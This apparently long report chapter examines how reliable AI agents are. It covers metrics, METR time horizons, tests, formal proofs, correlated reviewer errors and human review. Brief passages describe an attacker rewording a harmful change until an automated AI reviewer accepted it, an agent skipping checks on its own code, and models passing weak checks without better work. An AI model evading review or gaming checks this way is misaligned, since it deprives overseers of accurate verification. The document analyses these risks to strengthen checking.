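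Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score. They exclude safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. Over 24 months of releases, the combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

### Calibration, and knowing which answers to doubt

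An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it gets 80% right of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task, sorted the tasks into bins by that rating, and compared confidence with accuracy in each bin:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

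Here n_b is the number of tasks in the bin and N is the total number of tasks. Many older models did badly on this measure, and recent models, especially Claude models, are noticeably better.

An agent can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are reliable. If the steady agent reports 80% confidence on all 100 jobs, it is perfectly calibrated, but the firm still can't tell which results to check. With a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, where answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, the agent would decline every job, including the 80 it always gets right.

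Users who want to know which results to doubt need an agent with high discrimination, which is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The steady agent would have perfect discrimination if it reported 100% confidence on its 80 good jobs and 0% on the others. Real agents are far from this. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors.

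### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Making agents more capable guarantees high consistency only once they solve nearly every task. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, but only 0.36 at 80% and zero at 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the parts of reliability are independent of capability, so a weak system can be dependable within its range while a strong one is erratic. In their results, two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts unattended.

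The reply seems right for agents in actual use. Users delegate harder work as models improve, so accuracy on that work may not approach 99% even if accuracy on every fixed benchmark does.

The consistency result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. When a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the model has improved. Some of the flat trend could come from models passing through this middle range of success rates. If that were the main cause, consistency should have been lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. On GAIA, it instead mostly rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

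### METR's time horizon

For software, the best-known measure of agents has a success rate built into its definition. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes with a probability of 50%. The agent itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets the number. METR pays professionals to do its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

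p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so a user who wanted an 80% chance of success had to choose tasks about a tenth as long. METR's task suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, and Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. According to the same account, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

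A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always solve some of them and never solve others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task from this group was therefore at least 33%, compared with 3% if it had a 50% chance on every task. But its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries was at most two thirds, rather than 97%.

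The pattern holds across models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models. If runs were independent, and success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures. In fact 83% were. On software tasks, then, real agents behave more like the steady agent than a success rate alone would suggest. This doesn't contradict the low consistency on GAIA and τ-bench, because METR's tasks range in length from a few seconds to 30 hours, and many are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

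### A constant failure rate

METR publishes no 99% horizon, although a user who plans to skip checking would want one. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple model could supply it. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. The chance of surviving to the end then decays like a radioactive substance:

p(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

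where λ is the failure rate and h, the 50% horizon, acts as the half-life. The task length for a success rate of q is

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 0.8 the factor is 0.322, and for q = 0.99 it is 0.0145. A 40-hour horizon at 50% success therefore shrinks to about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. The same compounding of errors makes long Tower of Hanoi solutions fail.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are close to what a constant failure rate predicts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's revised estimates of its time horizon as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, where a constant rate predicts 18 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 fits badly. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the estimate is 70 minutes.

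Part of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which makes the fitted logistic curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over two. A constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is fairly close. But the failures METR removed were real, and Ord's model does not account for them well. With a half-life of 12 hours, an agent should fail a one-minute task only about once in a thousand tries. Agents, like people, seem to have some risk of failure that doesn't depend on task length. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.

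METR also tried a more general curve, from a family that engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5, or 0.66 after a correction for errors in the human times. On tasks left out of the fit, this curve and the logistic one did about equally well, so these results don't show which is right. The choice matters a lot at high success rates. The table uses a 50% horizon of 40 hours and assumes that current models' curves have the same shape as that of Opus 4.6.

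| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant failure rate** | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| **Falling failure rate (κ = 0.66)** | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| **METR's logistic curve** | 4 hours | 1 minute |

The answers differ by a factor of about three at 80% and more than 30 at 99%. The figures in the last column are not a sound basis for planning, but they suggest that 35 minutes is an optimistic reading of a 40-hour horizon.

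More data would be hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent successes without a failure, which is more than the number of tasks in METR's suite as of March. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But METR (2026) warned in January that critical, hard-to-verify tasks may need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. On Ord's model, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks of 70 minutes or less.

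### Errors that agents repair

Ord's model seems to assume that an agent can't recover from a mistake, but agents did recover from mistakes in most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

The model can still hold when agents repair their errors, because λ counts only fatal errors. A half-life of 40 hours means about 1.7 fatal errors per 100 hours of human work. If the agent repairs 90% of its serious errors, it makes about 17 of them in that time. If it learned to repair 95%, the fatal error rate would halve and the time horizon would double at every success rate, reaching 80 hours at 50% success. A modest improvement in noticing mistakes could therefore account for a large increase in time horizon, even if the agent makes mistakes just as often.

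The curve changes shape only if the risk of an error, or the chance of repairing it, changes during a run. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the plan. In models that answer without reasoning at length first, earlier errors made later ones more likely, so the failure rate rose with length and long tasks were harder than Ord's model predicts. When Qwen3 reasoned at length first, it stayed relatively stable up to turn 100.

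When a user asks a model to reconsider its answers, it sometimes changes correct ones to wrong ones. If an agent has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a second look corrects 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains six right answers and loses eight. An evaluation that counted only the corrections would wrongly show an improvement.

METR's data suggest that the failure rate per hour falls as tasks get longer, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if agents did not become more reliable as they worked. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 400 hours. Average success is 75% on four-hour tasks and 47% on 40-hour tasks. If the early rate of loss had continued, it would be about 5% at 40 hours. The average failure rate per hour falls steeply, although it is constant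 for each task, because nearly all the successes at 40 hours come from the easier half. The unanimous runs that Nguyen and Fithian counted suggest that tasks do differ this much in difficulty.

For someone who delegates work, the mix of easy and hard tasks matters more than the average. A firm whose jobs resemble the easy half could rely on an agent for tasks far beyond its published horizon, while a firm whose jobs resemble the hard half would find it unreliable well short of that horizon. A firm can learn which kind of jobs it has only by running the agent on them several times.

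### How firm the numbers are

Time horizons have attracted much statistical criticism in 2026, some of it from METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few machine-learning tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

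The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that a single person's time is typically within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. The longest tasks rely heavily on guesses; when METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The very longest times are also likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this raises the horizons of the best models.

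An opposite bias makes the tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that the people METR timed could drop a task that was going badly, that most had to stop at around eight hours, and that only successful attempts counted. Slow attempts were therefore more likely to be left out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

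Nguyen and Fithian question what a given increase in time horizon means. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but it hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon went from three minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, though both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart. Current models are well past this flat stretch, but nobody knows whether there is another among tasks that take weeks.

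The sharpest disagreement is about the 80% horizons. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that they are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower success more than the easy ones raise it. METR found that reasonable changes to its curve could instead double the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss is right that difficulty varies, but Nguyen and Fithian also account for this in their preferred analysis, and for the strongest models their curves nearly match those from a simpler logistic fit. A tenfold error therefore seems unlikely when the horizons are used to describe how often an agent succeeds on tasks of a given length. A user whose tasks are harder than METR's could still see a gap that large.

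Estimates of how fast the horizons are growing are much more reliable than estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Moss thinks that correcting the lengths would shift forecasts by about a year at most, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so the trend can be right even if every individual figure is wrong. But someone deciding whether to check an agent's work on a particular job needs to know how long the horizon is, and that remains uncertain.

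### Comparing agents with fallible people

People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed threshold of 50% or 80% may hold agents to a standard that nobody meets. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead to measure the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

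The result depends on where two shallow curves cross, and when they fall at nearly the same rate, a slight change in either can move the crossing point a long way. The title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a horizon of about 844,000 years. In that piece, the measure's inventor agrees that the estimates are quite sensitive to the human data and that METR needs better data. But a stronger set of human results moved the estimated date at which models match people only from early to late 2026. The human failure rates also partly reflect the eight-hour cut-off and the freedom to drop a task, neither of which professionals would have in a job.

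The objection is fair when a firm is choosing between an agent and a contractor. An agent that succeeds half the time on week-long projects may be the better choice if contractors without prior knowledge of the project do no better. But this comparison doesn't help the firm decide whether to rely on the result unchecked, because that depends on how often the work is wrong and whether anyone will notice. When one of METR's contractors dropped a task, METR knew the attempt had failed, whereas an agent that fails silently gives the firm no such signal.

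## Checking by tests, proofs and other models

A silent failure does no harm if a check catches it before anyone relies on the result. Many people therefore argue that delegation is safe even when models are unreliable, because checking work is easier than doing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the answer takes only a minute.

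The argument needs four premises:

- A specification exists, so there is something to check the work against.
- The checker is sound, meaning that it never passes work that breaks the specification.
- The checker's mistakes are independent of the author's.
- Checking costs less than doing the work.

Factoring satisfies all four, but other work may not. How good a checker has to be also depends on how often the author is right. Suppose a share p of attempts are right and all of these pass, while a wrong attempt passes with probability f. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

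(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

A checker that is good enough for routine jobs can let through too many errors on hard ones, because more of the attempts are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of attempts are correct, about 2.4% of the accepted work is wrong. If only 9% are correct, as with OpenAI's mathematics problems, about half of the accepted work is wrong.

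### Tests

A test suite specifies a program by example, and says nothing about inputs it leaves out. This Python function should report whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a leap-year function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It passes tests that expect "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2024. The programmer remembers that century years are special and adds a test for 2000, which the function also passes because 2000 was a leap year. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

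The usual measures of a test suite's quality would not reveal the gap. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100%. Mutation testing makes small changes to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail. Changing 4 to 5, or "==" to "!=", would make one of these tests fail. Both measures start from the code as written, so neither can detect a missing condition.

More tests help if the bug affects enough inputs. The function gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, so ten years chosen at random would all miss the bug 93% of the time, while 764 would miss it only 0.3% of the time. HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems first used to test Codex, had an average of about ten tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues raised that to about 764 with EvalPlus, which they introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They had ChatGPT write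 new inputs for each problem, then used a program to generate many more by varying those inputs and to compare each solution's output with a reference solution's. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The researchers also found faults in 18 of the original reference solutions.

A similar problem affects tests from real projects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu re-examined patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark had counted 7.8% of the patches as correct although they failed the developers' full test suite. The researchers also generated tests to expose differences between each patch and the accepted fix. Altogether, they estimated that the published scores were 6.2 percentage points too high.

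Random tests are unlikely to find bugs that very few inputs trigger. The Python version of the unsigned C function that adds one to a number is wrong for only one input out of 4.3 billion. A run of a million random tests has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the bug, whereas a programmer who knows about overflow would test the largest value first.

### Proofs and weak specifications

A proof can cover every input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer states what each method requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its result. Dafny turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. If the solver succeeds, for every permitted input the method finishes, avoids errors such as division by zero and returns a result that meets the stated condition. In Lean, a person or model writes the proof, and a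 small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. Both guarantees cover only the formal statement, so, as with CompCert, somebody still has to judge whether that statement describes what the user wants.

Suppose someone specifies sorting as "no item in the result is larger than a later one". Dafny would accept this program:

```
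method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{ b := []; }
```

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the result be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Requiring the result to be as long as the input excludes this program, but still allows one that returns a list of zeros of that length. To rule out both, the specification must also require the result to contain exactly the input's items, each the same number of times.

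Models often produce proofs that establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems with a published method that writes each solution in Dafny before translating it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 solutions, but it would be misleading to read that as a success rate. Of the accepted solutions, 94.7% had no "ensures" condition stating what the result should be, so the proofs showed little more than that the code would finish without certain errors. The method's example prompts didn't include such conditions either, so the model was following its instructions.

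Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The researchers don't attribute all of these failures to weak specifications, since the tests could also be wrong. They give an example of a weak specification for a function that should return the largest number in a list. It requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that always returns 0 passes.

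People write faulty specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". With that mistake, the condition "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item" would become "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest item", which no program can satisfy when given an empty list.

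An error like that tends to be noticed because nobody can prove that correct code meets the specification. An error that weakens a specification is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed entries. Comparing the specification with the original problem description exposed far more of the errors than trying to prove code against it.

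### Writing and combining verified code

Given a sound specification, models have become much better at producing code with a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best published score on DafnyBench, a benchmark of Dafny programs with missing proof hints, rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single model. An agent described in *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7%. On CLEVER, the original evaluation completed one of 161 problems from description to proved code. Sosso and colleagues' best agent completed 59 under the benchmark's rules. It completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems when the researchers also accepted specifications that differed from the reference but were valid readings of the description. The original evaluation used older models and allowed only ten minutes, so part of the increase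 comes from a more generous setup.

Scores are much lower on harder problems. *VeriContest* (2026) uses competitive-programming tasks in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57% of them and correct code for 98%, but a valid proof for only 14%. It managed all three on the same problem 6.8% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives 7.7%, so 6.8% is roughly what we would expect if failures at each stage were independent. GPT-5.5 is no longer current, and models that can settle famous conjectures presumably also write better proofs about programs.

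Feedback from a verifier makes generated code much more likely to pass verification. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Java controllers for three robots, then extracted formal models of the code for three verifiers. They turned each failure into an instruction for the next attempt. All 15 runs with this feedback produced verified code, while none of 30 single attempts did. When the model received only compiler errors, every run failed verification. But the largest controller had only 618 lines, and the method works only for a restricted subset of Java.

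Most software is larger, so verified parts have to work together, which they do through their contracts. For example, a binary search requires a sorted list and a sorting method ensures one, so nobody has to re-examine the sort to prove the search correct. However, a weak contract also weakens what is proved about the combined program. If the firm's bookkeeping program used the sorting method that returns an empty list, the search would correctly report that every invoice number was missing from that list. Clerks would be unable to find any invoices, even though every part had a valid proof.

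Older models had great trouble when a proof had to cover several functions. Wei and colleagues cite DafnyCOMP, a benchmark on which success fell by 92% in such cases. More recently, agents have built much larger proofs. Ten agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that decompressing any compressed file under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the separate proofs about the compression format matter too.

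Programmers can't combine agents as safely as they combine verified code, because a prompt doesn't define exact conditions and an agent's behaviour varies. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore studies the reliability of combined agents without assuming that they fail independently. If four agents each succeed 95% of the time and a job needs all four, the job succeeds 81% of the time if their failures are independent. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 80%, if no two agents ever fail on the same job, to 95%, if all four always fail together.

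### The 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, the specification is often available before the work starts, which makes it easier to see what a formal proof adds. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs or correct statements.

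About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error of that kind would normally stop a Lean proof from compiling, because the next step would no longer follow. The withdrawals are consistent with this benefit but are not strong evidence of it, because all three go back to one error, and a randomly placed error would more likely than not have fallen among the 55% of manuscripts without Lean code.

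Lean code also has to prove the intended theorem. Xena gives a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's last theorem that covers all natural numbers instead of only positive ones. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a proof of the easier theorem will compile.

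About 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI claimed only that the release included formalizations of many of the proofs, and it planned to add more. But someone who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

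The formal proof may also differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found this mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, since a valid Lean proof of a correct statement is enough to establish it. But Lean hasn't checked the written argument, which matters to mathematicians who want to reuse it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst possible texts and doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary ones.

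### Bugs in the proof checker

Even a correctly formalized statement with an accepted proof can be false if the checker has a bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof.

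The disproof was wrong. It exploited two unrelated bugs, which De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but a different bug made it accept the invalid expression that Kumar's proof had placed there. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel one hour after receiving a bug report. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

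Lean's users had relied on separate checkers to prevent this. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) had argued that disagreements between checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. After the Collatz incident, Paulson (2026) objected in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura gave examples. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in security to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the bugs the AI found. This evidence favours using several checkers, though the bugs came from a deliberate search and not from ordinary proofs.

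Lean's protection is now stronger because it ships with con-leche, a checker that has a formal proof of consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause problems, so a second version is written in another language, Rust. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent exploit a checker bug without being asked to.

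For verified software, bugs outside the proof are probably a greater risk than bugs in the checker. In March, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the Lean version of zlib as "Not tested. Proved." *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test in which Claude ran the program on 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. Claude did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software used by every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, and for an enormous n this sum wrapped around to about 23. Claude also crashed the program's archive reader, which had not been proved correct, with a 156-byte file that gave its own size as several exabytes.

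### Correlated errors

For the many tasks that have no formal specification, people often ask a second model to review the work or let several models vote. Engineers tried a similar approach with human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely be wrong at the same time.

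Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

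Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong together.

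To see what correlation does to a review, suppose each of two reviewers misses a wrong patch with probability m, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

and the chance that the second reviewer catches a patch that the first one missed is (1 − m)(1 − ρ). The table uses m = 20%.

| **Correlation between misses** | **Both miss a wrong patch** | **Second reviewer catches what the first missed** |
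|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If two reviewers each miss 1% of wrong patches and their errors are independent, both would miss one wrong patch in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both would miss about one in 900.

Sosso and colleagues' audit of CLEVER allows a rough estimate of how strongly newer models' misses are correlated. Their combined annotation, based on Claude's runs, marked 81 problems as flawed. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of these and Kimi K2.5 flagged 62 (77%), but Kimi caught only one of the five that GPT-5.4 missed. The correlation between their misses is therefore about 0.34. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five GPT-5.4 misses, and it excludes any flaws that Claude also missed. Each model was a useful reviewer by itself,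 but adding Kimi to GPT-5.4 helped little.

Voting also fails to correct errors that the voters share. Three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, but three copies of the steady agent would still be right only 80% of the time. Voting worked for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi because the model's errors were scattered across many small steps. It would not have helped with the Astropy bug, which two models misread in the same way every time.

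Giving reviewers different information can make them more independent than using a different brand of model. In the system described in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent turns the eligibility rules in a document into a formal specification. Another writes code from its own reading of the document and sees only the names and types of the specification's variables. Dafny then tries to prove that the code matches the specification. If the agents read a threshold differently, the proof fails and exposes the ambiguity. But the proof succeeds if both misread it the same way, so the researchers treat a first success only as apparent agreement and test it further.

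Review is also less reliable when the author can keep trying. Suppose 4% of wrong patches get past two independent reviewers. An agent that submits up to 20 different wrong patches, stopping when one gets through, succeeds 56% of the time. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker kept rewording the description of a harmful change until an automated reviewer accepted it, which worked in every case tried. Zinovyeva and colleagues built a coding assistant for car software that lets developers run the checks themselves, because an agent may decide that its own code doesn't need checking. In a two-week trial with nine developers, the checking tool was the one they reported using most.

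Proofs and models can also complement each other. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the blockchain company Category reports that formal verification exposed bugs in its software that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The company has no obvious interest in the result, but a few chosen examples don't show how often formal verification finds bugs that a model missed.

### What checking costs

Checking has to be quicker when most attempts fail. If writing and checking one attempt takes t hours of work, and a share p of attempts succeed, each good result takes t / p hours on average. Delegating a job that a person could do in 100 hours therefore saves time only if each attempt takes less than 80 hours at a success rate of 80%, or less than nine hours at a success rate of 9%.

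Once a formal proof exists, checking it easily meets that limit. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs need more powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's last theorem, which then had 13 million lines, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even that check takes little effort compared with having an expert read a long proof line by line.

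Most of the remaining work is in the specification. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

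Software also needs a written specification. Wei and colleagues wrote between 23 and 81 requirements for each of their robot controllers, or about one for every eight to twelve lines of Java. That expense may be justified for a reactor or a submarine, but fully specifying the bookkeeping program would cost far more than fixing the clerk's one-cent tax error.

Simpler checks cover less, and models can do well on them without writing better code. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored C code with simple pattern-matching programs that flag rule violations, such as a missing check for a null pointer. The models' code broke fewer rules than code a company's engineers had written and shipped. But the models had received the rules in their prompts, and the researchers concluded that the scores reflected what the checkers measure rather than better quality.

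## Review by people

For work that has no formal specification, the last check is usually a person who reads it. Suppose an agent's patch for the clerk's tax complaint changes issued invoices, which a note in the repository forbids, and a colleague approves it. If the colleague read the note but assumed the agent knew better, the cause was automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. If the colleague had ten minutes for six patches and never reached the note, the cause was lack of time. If the colleague skimmed the patch because the agent had got the last hundred like it right and an error would be easy to undo, the trust was justified, even though it will sometimes let an error through. The project's history shows an approval in all three cases, so approval rates alone can't reveal automation bias.

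Automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) illustrates with code. People make an error of commission when they accept something wrong that the machine proposed, such as a duplicated routine, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine failed to address, such as a missing test. Omissions are especially easy to miss in a pull request because it shows the lines that changed, not the ones that should have changed.

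To stop a wrong patch, a reviewer has to know what the code should do, be able to spot the error, have time to look for it and have the power to reject it. All four conditions must hold, so if each holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do, review stops only about 41% of wrong patches.

### Knowing what the code should do

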